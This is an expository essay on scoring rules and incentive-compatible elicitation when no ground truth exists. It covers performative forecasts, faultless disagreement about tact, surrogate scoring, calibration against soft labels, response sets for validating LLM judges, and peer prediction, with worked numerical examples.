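Each report must be the probability of a well-defined event. A rater who calls a reply "70% tactful" might be 70% sure it is tactful. She might instead expect 70% of people to find it tactful, or think it is fairly tactful but could be better. An underspecified question also fails to define an event, because even a scorer who knew everything about the reply couldn't say whether *y* was 1 or 0.

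Finally, the report must not influence the outcome. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) says that McCarthy listed this among his assumptions in 1956. None of the four ways to lack a ground truth breaks this assumption directly, but it can fail when the scorer replaces the missing truth with an outcome built from ratings. If the outcome is the majority answer and the other raters are evenly split, a rater's own vote decides the outcome she is scored against. The scorer can prevent this by leaving her vote out of the count.

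### When the report changes the outcome

Leaving out a forecaster's vote doesn't stop her report from affecting the outcome if the other raters can see it. Suppose she predicts whether the next reader will find a reply tactful, and the reader sees her forecast first. Raising the forecast by 0.1 raises the chance of a "yes" by 0.02, and a forecast of 0.7 makes the chance 0.7. So 0.7 is the only forecast that still matches her belief after she has made it.

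Under the quadratic reward, she expects to earn 0.790 if she reports 0.7. Her best report is about 0.77, which earns 0.793 on average, even though she then puts the chance at only 0.71. The higher forecast makes the reader's answer easier to predict, and she gains more from that than she loses by exaggerating.

*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) proved that every strictly proper rule has cases like this. Under fairly mild conditions, the best-scoring report almost never matches the forecaster's belief. In simulations with the quadratic rule, errors of more than 5–10% were common. For yes/no questions, a scorer who knows a limit on the forecaster's influence can choose a rule that makes the error as small as she likes, but this is impossible with three or more outcomes. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary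 Prediction* (Chan, 2022) also found that strictly proper rules fail to deter manipulation, and proposed a simple class of rules that deters it in a model with audits.

When a forecast affects the outcome, there may be no correct forecast. In a simplified example from Boeken and colleagues, officials impose social distancing whenever the forecast chance of many Covid-19 cases exceeds one half, and distancing always works. If the forecast is high, officials prevent the outbreak, and if it is low, they do nothing and many cases follow, so the forecast is wrong either way. Correct forecasts exist if the forecaster predicts separately what would happen with and without distancing, but ordinary proper rules still generally fail to elicit them. For a panel of raters, an easier remedy is to keep all reports secret until everyone has answered.

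### Whether there is a fact about tact

Secrecy doesn't support the premise that an outcome exists. Suppose Ana, from group A in the invented panel, and Ben, from group B, both read the reply to the job applicant carefully. Ana says it is tactful, and Ben says it isn't. Philosophers call this a faultless disagreement if neither of them has made a mistake. According to *Alethic pluralism, deflationism and faultless disagreement* (2021), the term seems to have first appeared in print in Max Kölbel's *Faultless Disagreement* (2004). Kölbel gives the example of two people who both know the works of Matisse and Picasso well and disagree about which of them was the better artist.

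He also sets out a short argument that no disagreement is faultless. If the reply is tactful, Ben believes something untrue, and if it isn't, Ana does. Either way, one of them has made a mistake, because believing something untrue is a mistake. A scorer who scores Ana and Ben against the same outcome has in effect accepted this argument.

Realists accept it too. They think either Ana or Ben is wrong, even if nobody can ever find out which. On this view, a scoring rule for tact makes sense, but the scorer can't compute the score, as with any hidden fact. Kölbel objects that people plainly treat some disputes differently. Two people who disagree about how many others are in the room will count again, but they won't examine sardines to settle whether sardines are tasty.

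Kölbel finds a milder realism in the work of Crispin Wright. On this view, Ana and Ben may both have considered the evidence and reasoned flawlessly, even though one of them has a false belief. Kölbel is puzzled that a flawless method could lead someone to a false belief. The view would also be a problem for a scorer who hoped to ask an expert, because the expert's method could be no better than Ana's or Ben's.

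Other philosophers, whom Kölbel calls indexical relativists, deny that Ana and Ben disagree. They say that Ana's sentence means something like "my standards count this reply as tactful" and Ben's means "mine don't", so both can be true. There is then one outcome per rater, but the scorer learns about it only from the rater's own report, so she has nothing independent to score that report against. In another version, the sentence refers to the standards of the speaker's group, so there is one outcome per group, which a scorer could observe by conducting a survey. In both versions, Ana and Ben don't contradict each other, although they certainly seem to.

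Under assessment relativism, a view associated with the philosopher John MacFarlane, Ana and Ben still contradict each other. Ana accepts the same claim that Ben rejects, but the claim is true or false only relative to the standards of whoever assesses it. *Relativism, Assertion and Disagreement in Matters of Taste* (Buekens, 2009) describes the view as holding that both speakers are right and neither has misunderstood the other.

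If so, *y* has no value until the scorer chooses an assessor. In the invented panel, 83% of group A and 25% of group B found the reply tactful. If the assessor is a random member of group A, a rater who knows these figures should report 0.83. That includes Ben, even though he finds the reply tactless. If the assessor is a random member of group B, Ana should report 0.25. The rule is strictly proper in both cases, but it elicits a forecast of the assessor's answer, which may differ from the rater's own judgement.

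On simple versions of expressivism, calling a reply tactful is more like applauding it than describing it. The sentence is neither true nor false, so *y* has no value and no report can be accurate or inaccurate. Ana can still be truthful in the sense of applauding only what she likes.

Philosophers have not settled this dispute. Cohnitz and Marques, in *Disagreements*, describe the common inference that if disagreements on a subject are faultless, there are no objective truths about it. Schafer (2011), in *Faultless Disagreement and Aesthetic Realism*, argues that the kind of faultless disagreement we find in matters of taste is compatible with realism. *The nature of disagreement* (2021) rejects both the relativist and the absolutist models as empirically inadequate and explains such disagreements as clashes of preferences. A scorer doesn't need to settle the dispute if she can ask a question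 that avoids it, such as "Would most people in group B call this reply tactful?"

### Borderline cases

The reply might also be neither clearly tactful nor clearly tactless. It is then unclear what it would mean for a belief about its tactfulness to be accurate.

In 1998 the philosopher James Joyce used accuracy to argue that rational beliefs obey the laws of probability. Suppose a rater gives a probability of 0.3 to "the reply is tactful" and also 0.3 to "the reply is not tactful". If exactly one of these is true, her squared errors sum to 0.49 + 0.09 = 0.58, whichever it is. If she had given 0.5 to each, the sum would have been 0.50. She would have been closer to the truth in either case, so her pair of beliefs is irrational.

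This reasoning assumes that one of the two statements is true and the other false. *Gradational accuracy and nonclassical semantics* (Williams, 2012) generalises Joyce's argument to do without that assumption. Suppose there is a third possibility, in which the reply is borderline and both statements have a truth value of 0. The rater's squared errors then add up to 0.18, compared with 0.50 for someone who gave 0.5 to each, so her beliefs are no longer worse in every possible case.

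Williams showed that, on Joyce's other assumptions, rational beliefs are weighted averages of the possible assignments of truth values. Weights of 30% on "tactful", 30% on "not tactful" and 40% on "borderline" give a belief of 0.3 in "tactful" and 0.3 in "not tactful", even though ordinary probabilities for a statement and its negation must add up to 1.

A scoring rule can therefore handle borderline cases, as long as the scorer specifies their truth values. If she had given both statements a value of 0.5, a rater who was certain that the reply was borderline should report 0.5. A rater who had no idea whether it was wholly tactful or wholly tactless should also report 0.5, so the scorer couldn't tell the two raters apart. She would also have to find out which replies are borderline, and people may disagree about that too.

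### A real outcome observed with errors

The repair is easier when there is a real outcome but the scorer has only someone else's error-prone report of it. Suppose the chatbot also told the user that she may apply to the same employer again after six months. This claim is either true or false. A checker looks it up but gives the wrong answer 20% of the time in either case.

A rater is 90% sure that the claim is right. She expects the checker to say "right" with probability

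0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74

If the scorer compares her report with the checker's answer under the quadratic rule, she should report 0.74, which is closer to 0.5 than her actual belief because the checker makes errors.

Liu, Wang and Chen (2020), in *Surrogate Scoring Rules*, remove this effect with a correction that researchers in machine learning had devised for training on wrongly labelled data. The scorer replaces the original reward *S* with a new reward *R*, which depends on the checker's answer (1 for "right", 0 for "wrong"). She chooses *R* so that the checker's errors cancel out on average:

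if the claim is right: 0.8 *R*(*r*, 1) + 0.2 *R*(*r*, 0) = *S*(*r*, 1)

if the claim is wrong: 0.2 *R*(*r*, 1) + 0.8 *R*(*r*, 0) = *S*(*r*, 0)

These are two equations with two unknowns. In general, if *e*₁ is the chance that the checker rejects a right claim and *e*₀ is the chance that she accepts a wrong one, the solution is

*R*(*r*, 1) = [(1 − *e*₀) *S*(*r*, 1) − *e*₁ *S*(*r*, 0)] / (1 − *e*₁ − *e*₀)

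*R*(*r*, 0) = [(1 − *e*₁) *S*(*r*, 0) − *e*₀ *S*(*r*, 1)] / (1 − *e*₁ − *e*₀)

The table shows the effect on a rater who believes 0.9.

| Reward | Report | Checker says "right" | Checker says "wrong" | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 0.74 | 0.93 | 0.45 | 0.81 |
| Uncorrected | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.78 |
| Corrected | 0.74 | 1.09 | 0.29 | 0.88 |
| Corrected | 0.90 | 1.26 | −0.08 | 0.91 |

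With the correction, honest reporting is again her best strategy, and her expected reward is 0.91, the same as if the scorer could see the truth. But her reward depends more on luck. Liu and colleagues show that its variance grows with the inverse square of 1 − *e*₁ − *e*₀. When both error rates are 20%, the variance is about 2.8 times that of the uncorrected reward, and when both are 40%, it is 25 times as large. When the two rates add up to 1, the checker's answer gives no information about the claim, so no correction is possible.

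The checker's mistakes must also be independent of what the rater knows, given the truth. If both relied on the same outdated web page, they would tend to make the same mistake, and the correction would not remove it.

### Estimating the error rates from three raters

Often there is no checker, so Liu and colleagues use another rater, chosen at random. They randomly convert that rater's probability into a yes/no answer, so that a report of 0.8 becomes "right" with probability 0.8. They estimate the checker's error rates from how often raters agree.

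Let *p* be the share of claims that are right, *u* the chance that a randomly chosen rater's answer is "right" when the claim is right, and *v* the chance that it is "right" when the claim is wrong. The scorer counts how often one rater, two raters and three raters all say "right":

one rater: *p u* + (1 − *p*) *v*

two raters: *p u*² + (1 − *p*) *v*²

three raters: *p u*³ + (1 − *p*) *v*³

Suppose that, over many claims, one rater says "right" 62% of the time, two raters both say it 46% of the time, and three all say it 36.08% of the time. If raters answered independently of the claims, two of them would both say "right" only 38% of the time (0.62 squared). In this model, only the truth could make them agree more often. Solving the equations gives *u* = 0.8 and *v* = 0.2, so the error rate is 20% in both directions. Counting agreement among four or more raters adds no information.

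The equations leave one ambiguity. The counts fit equally well whether 70% of the claims are right and raters are usually correct, or 30% are right and raters usually say the opposite of the truth. The scorer must therefore know whether more or fewer than half of the claims are right, and the method fails if exactly half are.

With enough raters and claims, and a suitably curved scoring rule, honest reporting is a rater's best strategy whatever the others do, as long as their average report carries some information about the truth. This guarantee is stronger than most peer prediction methods offer, but it requires that the claims be similar in kind, that each rater use the same strategy on all of them, and that raters' information be independent given the truth.

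Liu and colleagues tested the method on 14 sets of forecasts and quiz answers, on topics such as geopolitics, state capitals and the prices of artworks. They knew the correct answers, so they could compare the surrogate scores with the true ones. The correlation between the two exceeded 0.8 in nine sets under both the quadratic and the logarithmic rules. For the next-best method, which scores people against an adjusted average of everyone's forecasts, the correlation exceeded 0.8 in at most six. The test shows that surrogate scores can identify accurate people, but not that they make people honest, because the researchers calculated the scores afterwards from existing data.

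A project on scientific claims used surrogate scoring for questions that would never resolve. According to *Replication Markets* (2020), it was still difficult to find a substitute for the truth whose error rates were known, and without the truth the project team could say little about whether they had identified the best experts.

### When disagreement is not error

The same method can also score judgements of tact. Suppose that 70% of a chatbot's replies are gentle and 30% are frank. Each gentle reply seems tactful to 80% of people, and each frank reply to 20%. Everyone reports their own response honestly. The scorer again counts 62%, 46% and 36.08%, and the equations again give an error rate of 20%, although nobody has made an error.

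The correction then does harm. A rater who likes frank replies might find one of them tactful when only 20% of people would agree with her. If the scorer compares her with a random other rater and makes no correction, her best report is 0.2, which accurately forecasts that share. With the correction, her best report is 0, because the method treats the majority view as the truth and removes the other 20% as noise. If she reports her own view with certainty, she earns 0 on average, the lowest possible average.

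Liu and Chen (2018) wrote in *Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum*, an earlier version of the work, that error rates can also represent subjectivity in people's beliefs and observations. This is reasonable if "subjectivity" means a tendency to misjudge a fact, such as overestimating the prices of paintings, but it doesn't work if there is no fact to misjudge. The 2020 paper distinguishes the two situations and treats questions such as how to rank a film as having no ground truth.

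Allowing for different kinds of rater doesn't solve the problem by itself. *Truthful Information Elicitation from Hybrid Crowds* (Han, Ruan and colleagues, 2021) presents methods for crowds in which some people can give a precise probability of sun tomorrow and others can only say whether sun is likely. But everyone's information concerns the same weather. Ana and Ben may disagree about the reply because they have different standards, and in that case more precise information about it wouldn't make them agree.

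### Checking some items against an expert

A scorer can hire an expert to check some of the items instead of estimating error rates from agreement, because a chance of a check is enough to reward honesty. Raters must not know in advance which items the expert will check. The scorer should choose them at random, because raters can neglect the harder items if the expert checks only the easy ones.

Checking fewer items weakens the incentive to report truthfully. Suppose the quadratic reward is worth up to $1 per item. A rater who believes 0.9 and reports 0.8 loses an average of one cent per item if the expert checks everything, but only a twentieth of a cent if the expert checks one item in twenty. To restore the incentive, the scorer can pay twenty times as much for each checked item. Average pay is then the same as when every item is checked, but it depends on fewer items and so varies more,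 which matters to raters who dislike risk.

At $30 per check, hiring an expert to check 50 of 1,000 items costs $1,500, compared with $30,000 for all of them. The checked items also provide a direct estimate of how often raters make mistakes, which the scorer can use to correct the scores on the other 950. This estimate is rough, though. If raters err on 20% of 50 correct claims, the margin of error is about 11 percentage points.

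The scorer can use an imperfect expert if there is a fact to find. When two experts disagree about whether a proof is valid, at least one is wrong, and the scorer can correct for their mistakes if she knows how often they make them. Two teachers of etiquette who disagree about whether a frank reply is tactful may instead be in the same position as Ana and Ben. If 70% of such teachers would call the reply tactful and the scorer picks one at random, the rater's best report is 0.7. If the rater knows which teacher the scorer has picked, she should predict that teacher's answer.

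A scorer who wants to apply expert standards can define the outcome as the majority verdict of a named panel of experts, who answer without seeing the raters' reports. All five premises then hold, but a rater who disagrees with the panel will earn the most by predicting its verdict rather than reporting her own opinion.

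## Calibration when human ratings are spread out

A majority verdict doesn't show how the panel split, so a forecaster who wants to describe a whole population has to say what share of it would call a reply tactful. The usual test of such forecasts is calibration, which means that when she forecasts 70%, raters should say "yes" 70% of the time. She can pass this test without noticing that one group of raters finds a reply tactful and another finds it tactless.

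### How the Brier score splits

Murphy showed in 1973 how to separate calibration from the other things that affect the average quadratic loss. Take all the occasions on which a forecaster gives the same report *r*, and let *o* be the share of them on which the event happens. Her average loss on those occasions is

(*r* − *o*)² + *o*(1 − *o*)

The first term is zero if she is calibrated. The second is the loss she would still have if her report matched the frequency exactly. Averaging over all her reports gives

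average loss = calibration error − resolution + uncertainty

Calibration error is the average of (*r* − *o*)². Uncertainty is *b*(1 − *b*), where *b* is the share of all occasions on which the event happens, so the forecaster has no control over it. Resolution is the average of (*o* − *b*)². It is high if she separates occasions when the event is likely from those when it is unlikely.

The forecaster who misleads his town says 10% when he believes 90%. If his private beliefs are calibrated, his resolution is 0.16 whether he lies or not. Uncertainty is 0.25 because it rains on half of all days, so honest forecasts would give him a loss of 0.25 − 0.16 = 0.09. Reversing them adds a calibration error of 0.64, which raises the loss to 0.73. The colleague who always says 50% has a loss of 0.25, because he has no calibration error and no resolution.

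The same formula applies to the invented panel, in which five of the six raters in group A and one of the four in group B called the reply tactful. The table compares three ways to forecast each rater's answer.

| Forecast | Calibration error | Resolution | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 for everyone | 0 | 0 | 0.240 |
| 5/6 for group A, 1/4 for group B | 0 | 0.082 | 0.158 |
| 0.9 for group A, 0.1 for group B | 0.012 | 0.082 | 0.170 |

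Forecasting 0.6 for everyone is perfectly calibrated, and so is forecasting each group's own rate. Checking calibration alone therefore wouldn't reveal that the single figure hides group B's view by averaging the groups together. The two forecasts do differ in loss. The forecaster who exaggerates the gap between the groups is miscalibrated as a result, but still gets a lower loss than the one who ignores the gap.

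The scorer could also check calibration within each group. The forecast of 0.6 is 23 percentage points too low for group A and 35 points too high for group B. But she can only do this if she already knows which groups to look at.

Averaging can hide differences between replies too. For example, one set of 100 replies might contain 60 that everyone finds tactful and 40 that nobody does, while in another set of 100, 60% of people find each reply tactful. A forecaster who always says 0.6 is right about every reply in the divided set but wrong about every reply in the unanimous one. With one rating per reply, the scorer gets about 60 "yes" answers from each set, so the forecaster looks calibrated on both, with a loss of about 0.24. A second rating for each reply reveals the difference, because two raters always agree about the unanimous replies but agree only 52% of the time about the divided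 ones.

### The honest report depends on the size of the panel

Suppose a forecaster knows that 60% of a large population would call a reply tactful. If the outcome is the answer of one randomly chosen person, she should report 0.60. If it is the majority answer of five randomly chosen people, she should report the chance that at least three of them say "yes":

10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ ≈ 0.68

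With 25 people the chance is about 0.85, and if the whole population votes, it is 1.

| Share of the population that would say yes | One random rater | Majority of 5 | Majority of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 55% | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.69 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.85 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.94 | above 0.99 |

The reports in a row are all truthful and rest on the same knowledge of the population. Someone who reads "0.85" in a dataset can't interpret it without knowing the panel size. It could mean that 85% of people would like the reply, or that 60% would and the scorer used a panel of 25. Similarly, a model trained to predict majority labels should become more certain about replies that divide people as the panels get larger.

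### Scoring against one random rater

A scorer can evaluate a forecast about thousands of people using one randomly chosen person's answer, without knowing the rating distribution. This works because the chance that a randomly chosen person says "yes" equals the share of people who would say "yes", so a strictly proper rule elicits the forecaster's estimate of that share. If the ratings run from one to five stars, the forecaster reports a share for each number of stars, and the scorer again draws one person.

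The reward does depend on luck. With the reward 1 − (*r* − *y*)², a forecaster who reports 0.6 gets 0.84 if the chosen rater says "yes" and 0.64 if he says "no". To reduce the luck, the scorer can draw several raters, score the forecast against each answer separately, and average the scores. If a share *m* of the panel says "yes", the average quadratic loss is

(*r* − *m*)² + *m*(1 − *m*)

The forecaster can't affect the second term, so the scorer can leave it out and compare the forecaster's report with the panel's share. If the scorer wants to know the share, she can't reduce the votes to a majority before scoring.

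A forecaster who is unsure what share of raters will say "yes" should report the average of her estimates. If she thinks that 40% and 80% are equally likely, she should report 60%, the same answer as someone who is certain that the share is 60%. To distinguish the two, the scorer can also ask for the chance that two randomly chosen raters both say "yes". The unsure forecaster should answer 40% and the certain one 36%.

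### Calibration against majority labels

In machine learning, a hard label is a single answer for each item, and a soft label gives the share of raters who chose each answer. The soft label for the reply to the job applicant is 60% "yes" and 40% "no". Plank observed in 2022 that most papers introducing methods for learning from divided ratings still tested those methods against hard labels.

Testing calibration against majority labels can penalise a model that correctly predicts how divided people are. The most common measure, expected calibration error, groups items by the probability the model gives to its top answer, then compares that probability with how often the top answer matches the label. Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 60% when asked whether each of 100 replies is tactful, and 60% of people do find each one tactful. If the labels are the majority answers of a very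 large panel, all 100 are "yes". The model's top answer always matches the label, but its confidence is only 60%, so its calibration error is 40 percentage points. A model that gave "yes" a probability of 100% every time would have no error. If each label came from a single random rater instead, about 60 of the labels would be "yes", so the first model's error would be near zero and the second's would be about 40 points.

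Plank reports that she, Baan and other colleagues found, in theory and in experiments, that measuring calibration against the majority is problematic when people inherently disagree. They proposed measures that compare a model with the distribution of human judgements on each item. Such measures can distinguish the 100 unanimous replies from the 100 divided ones if each reply has more than one rating.

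Expected calibration error also ignores the probabilities a model gives to answers other than its top one. Suppose that 60% of readers give a reply five stars and 40% give it four. A model that predicts 60% for five stars and 40% for one star gets the top answer and its confidence right, but is badly wrong about the other 40% of readers. Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026) rejected the measure for this reason in *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*.

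The Kullback–Leibler divergence from the human shares to the model's probabilities keeps the incentives of the logarithmic rule. Other measures that researchers have proposed for soft labels don't keep those incentives. One that Plank lists checks only whether the model's answers are more spread out on items where people's answers are also more spread out. A model could score perfectly on this measure while giving "no" a probability of 80% wherever 80% of people say "yes".

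The Jensen–Shannon divergence is a less obvious case. It averages the Kullback–Leibler divergences from the human shares and from the model's probabilities to the midpoint between them. When the scorer knows the true shares, an exact match gives the lowest divergence. With only one rating per item, though, the measure rewards some exaggeration, and a forecaster who believes the probability is 0.6 does best by reporting about 0.66.

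### Soft labels for ambiguous digits

Researchers had already found that models are more accurate when trained on soft labels. But collecting several new answers for each item can also correct errors in the original labels, which would raise accuracy too. Pavlovic and colleagues separated the two effects by training some models on soft labels and others on the majority answers from the same annotators.

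Some of the pictures came from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The others were blends of two digits, for which an existing model had supplied the probability of each label. The researchers recruited 480 people online, and each picture received about six annotations. Annotators answered "yes", "no" or "unsure" for every digit from 0 to 9.

The annotators agreed unanimously on about 60% of the handwritten digits but only 19% of the blended ones. Their majority answer differed from the original label for about 3% of the handwritten digits and about a third of the blended ones, so the existing model had been a poor substitute for asking people how they saw the blended digits.

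The researchers then trained three small neural networks six times each. On handwritten digits that had divided the annotators, soft labels in which "unsure" counted half gave higher accuracy than majority labels. The gain was 0.9 percentage points in the simplest network and 3.9 points in each of the other two. These gains are modest, since accuracy varied from run to run with standard deviations of 0.5 to 2.4 points. Pavlovic and colleagues consider the larger benefits to be better calibration on difficult pictures and more consistent results across runs.

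The result may not carry over to questions about tact. A handwritten digit has a ground truth, because its writer meant a particular digit, and annotators disagree about it mostly because the handwriting is hard to read. Ana and Ben can both read the chatbot's reply, so legibility doesn't explain their disagreement about its tact.

### When a rater finds both answers reasonable

Most rating forms make people choose one answer, which Guerdan and colleagues call forced choice. They compare it with asking raters to select every answer they find reasonable, which they call a response set. With a response set, an annotator who couldn't decide between a 4 and a 9 could select both.

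A soft label built from forced choices can't show how many raters found both answers reasonable. In the table, half of the raters who accept both answers choose "yes" when they must pick one.

| Accept only yes | Accept only no | Accept both | Choose yes | Find yes reasonable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 0% | 60% | 60% |
| 40% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% |
| 20% | 0% | 80% | 60% | 100% |

The soft label is 60% "yes" in all three cases, so adding more raters wouldn't distinguish them. Guerdan and colleagues prove that nobody can recover the response sets from forced choices alone if the task is underspecified, even when raters make no errors.

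To choose an LLM judge, a large language model that rates text in place of people, developers usually give the same forced-choice questions to people and to several candidate judges. They keep the judge whose answers agree best with the people's. But judges and people may differ in how they choose between options that seem equally good.

Suppose that 40% of people accept only "toxic" for some comment, 20% accept only "not toxic" and 40% accept both. If they have to choose one label, those who accept both give the commenter the benefit of the doubt and choose "not toxic", so 40% of people choose "toxic". Over many runs, Judge X produces the same response sets in the same proportions as people do, but it always chooses "toxic" when it accepts both, so it chooses "toxic" 80% of the time. Judge Y accepts only "toxic" in 40% of its runs and only "not toxic" in the other 60%, so its forced choices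 match the human proportions exactly.

Eighty percent of people find "toxic" a reasonable answer. Judge X's estimate matches this figure and judge Y's is 40%, yet the usual comparison would select judge Y. If the developers want to remove any comment that at least half of raters could reasonably call toxic, they would correctly remove this one using judge X but wrongly keep it using judge Y.

### How much worse the wrong judge performs

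Guerdan and colleagues measured how often a judge made the same decision as the human raters about whether to remove a text, and how far the judge misestimated the share of texts with some property, such as toxicity or fluency. They built 11 rating tasks from existing datasets and asked commercial models each question ten times, both as a forced choice and as a request for all reasonable answers.

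The human raters in those datasets had answered only forced-choice questions, so the researchers had to guess their response sets. They did this with a single number for each task, β, the chance that a rater who chose the negative answer would also have accepted the positive one. In the simple case where "yes" is the positive answer,

share who find "yes" reasonable = share who chose "yes" + β × share who chose "no"

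For the comment above, β is two-thirds, and the formula gives 0.4 + ⅔ × 0.6 = 0.8. The researchers didn't know β for people, so they tried a range of values based on those they had measured in the models. The measured values varied widely, for example from 0.1 to 0.53 when the models rated how fluent a summary was.

The standard ways of choosing a judge often led to the wrong choice. For fluency, one measure based on forced choices ranked GPT-3.5 Turbo above Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and following it would have added 28 percentage points to the error in the estimated share of fluent texts. This happened even assuming β was zero for people, because it wasn't zero for the models. In an example on Guerdan's code page for *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, o3-mini was the best judge but ranked fourth under forced choice.

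The 34% shortfall in Guerdan and colleagues' first version came from a single dataset, Civil Comments. The published version, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025), covers 11 tasks and nine models and reports a shortfall of up to 31%. Both figures are worst cases for the usual method and depend on assumed values of β, so they don't establish how badly it fails with real raters.

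The size of β for human raters therefore matters. If raters rarely find both answers reasonable, ordinary soft labels are nearly good enough. In an earlier version of the experiments, the best forced-choice measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence from people's answers to the judge's, did almost as well as response sets until β reached about 0.2 or 0.3. Measures based on majority labels did worse even when β was small.

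Developers can estimate β from a small sample. Guerdan and colleagues found that about 100 items with both forced-choice and response-set ratings were enough to choose a judge almost as well as with complete response sets. For developers who have only forced choices, an earlier version of their paper recommended the Kullback–Leibler divergence, but the code page now recommends the Jensen–Shannon divergence.

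Response sets also have drawbacks. Pavlovic and colleagues asked a separate question about each digit because survey research they cite found that people who could tick several boxes tended to tick the first plausible one and stop thinking. Response sets may also be the wrong measure for some uses. A developer who wants to know which of two replies users will vote for needs to predict forced choices, including how users break ties, whereas someone who decides which comments to remove may care more about whether "toxic" is a reasonable description.

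### What a spread of ratings mixes together

A 60% to 40% split among raters gives the same soft label whatever its cause. *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy*, an earlier workshop paper, distinguishes ambiguity, where raters lack the context to tell what a speaker meant, from vagueness, where the concept, such as "stereotype", has no clear definition. Raters may also disagree on principle or choose the wrong label by mistake.

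A forecaster who matches the recorded distribution also matches its mistakes, which is a fair objection to soft labels. If everyone finds a reply tactful but one rater in ten presses the wrong button, the recorded share is 90%. A strictly proper rule elicits a forecast of what raters will record, so the forecast is 0.9. The same error rate distorts the recorded share less when opinion is more evenly divided. If 62.5% of people find a reply tactful and each presses the wrong button 10% of the time, the recorded share is 60%.

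Majority labels reduce the effect of slips, but they also erase genuine minority views, so the objection still holds. It is better to measure the slips, either with attention checks, which Pavlovic and colleagues used to exclude careless annotators, or by asking the same people the same question some weeks later. If each rater slips 10% of the time, independently each time, 18% of them will give a different answer the second time. Ana and Ben should each mostly repeat their first answer.

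Repeating the question shows which answers are stable, but not why the others change. A rater who finds both answers reasonable and picks one at random will change her answer half the time without making a mistake. To count such raters, the scorer also has to ask for response sets, in which raters list every answer they find reasonable.

### How many ratings each item needs

Six ratings are weak evidence of how a population would divide over one item. If 60% of people would say "yes", a panel of six will contain two to five "yes" answers about 90% of the time. If 10% of people would dissent from the majority, a panel of six will be unanimous more than half the time. A larger crowd would probably have disagreed about some of the handwritten digits on which Pavlovic's annotators all agreed.

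Small panels do less harm when the scorer wants to compare forecasters over many items. A forecaster who reports exactly the right share of 0.6 has an average squared difference of 0.04 from the share in a panel of six, because of who happened to be on the panel. Every other forecaster's average on that item also rises by 0.04, so their expected order doesn't change. The scorer should not treat the 0.04 as evidence that the forecaster misunderstands people.

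Plank calls the balance between the number of items and the number of annotators an open challenge. But if new items cost nothing, 600 ratings give a more precise comparison of forecasters under the quadratic rule when spread over 600 replies than over 100. The scorer should still collect a second rating on some of the replies so that she can tell differences between replies from differences between raters. A precise estimate for a single reply requires far more ratings per reply. To estimate the share of people who find it tactful to within 10 percentage points, with 95% confidence, she needs about 90 ratings, and between 50 and 100 from each group that she wants to describe separately.

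## Peer prediction, which scores one report against another

A rating distribution describes what people think only if the raters report what they think. A flat fee gives them no reason to do this, or even to read the reply. Peer prediction pays a rater according to how well her report predicts another rater's report on the same item, or how much it helps someone else predict that report. The scoring rule uses the other rater's report in place of the outcome.

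The simplest version pays two raters whenever they agree, but this can reward lying. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2005), in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, give the example of an eBay seller with an excellent record. A buyer who has a bad experience still expects the next buyer to have a good one, so if she is paid only for matching the next buyer's report, she will report a good experience.

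### Turning a report into a forecast

Miller and colleagues solved this problem by having the scorer make the forecast. The rater says only "yes" or "no". The scorer works out what someone with that judgement should expect a second rater, the peer, to say, then scores this forecast against the peer's report with a strictly proper rule.

Suppose that half of a chatbot's replies are good and half are poor. Each rater judges 80% of the good replies and 30% of the poor ones to be tactful, or 55% overall. This example doesn't require a true answer about tact, because "good" can mean the kind of reply that 80% of people find tactful.

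A rater has just judged a reply tactful. The chance that it is a good one is now 0.5 × 0.8 / 0.55, or about 0.727, so she expects her peer to say "yes" with probability

0.727 × 0.8 + 0.273 × 0.3 = 0.664

If she had judged it tactless, the chance that it was good would be 0.222, and she would expect a "yes" with probability 0.411.

The scorer knows the same figures. If she reports "yes", he enters 0.664 as her forecast, and if she reports "no", he enters 0.411. He then pays her the quadratic reward, 1 − (forecast − *y*)², where *y* is 1 if the peer says "yes" and 0 otherwise. The table shows what she expects to earn if her peer is honest.

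| Her judgement | Reports yes | Reports no |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.777 | 0.713 |
| No | 0.694 | 0.758 |

Lying lowers her expected score by about 0.064 in both cases, the square of the gap between the two forecasts. She doesn't have to do this arithmetic herself, as long as she trusts the scorer to do it.

The method also works when paying for agreement fails. In a numerical example from Miller and colleagues, someone who has judged a product bad still thinks there is a 54% chance that the next person will judge it good. Under the logarithmic rule, her expected score is −0.69 if she reports "bad" and −0.75 if she reports "good". The forecast attached to "bad" already includes the 54% chance of a "good" report, so she gains nothing by reporting "good" herself.

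Honest raters also earn more than raters who don't read the reply. Someone who says "yes" without reading expects a score of 0.740, compared with an average of 0.768 for someone who reads and reports honestly. If reading takes effort worth 5 cents, the scorer needs to pay at least $1.75 per point to make reading worthwhile. Rescaling the payments this way doesn't affect honesty.

### What the scorer has to know

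The scorer's forecasts must match what the raters would expect. Miller and colleagues therefore assume a common prior, meaning that before seeing a reply, all the raters hold the same beliefs about replies and about each other, and that the scorer knows these beliefs.

Suppose a rater believes 90% of the replies are good, while the scorer still assumes 50%. After judging a reply tactless, she expects her peer to say "yes" with probability 0.66. The scorer would forecast that probability as 0.411 if she reported "no" and 0.664 if she reported "yes". The second forecast is almost exactly her own, so she expects a higher score for saying "yes" even though she found the reply tactless.

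Miller and colleagues suggest that a website could estimate the prior from its records. It might sort past products into nine types, from those that 10% of users rated highly to those that 90% did, and count the products of each type. In their illustration, one favourable report raises the expected chance of another from 50% to 59%. But the records are useful only if earlier users were honest. A site can also ask raters for their prior beliefs, preferably before they see the item, because seeing it may change what they think they believed.

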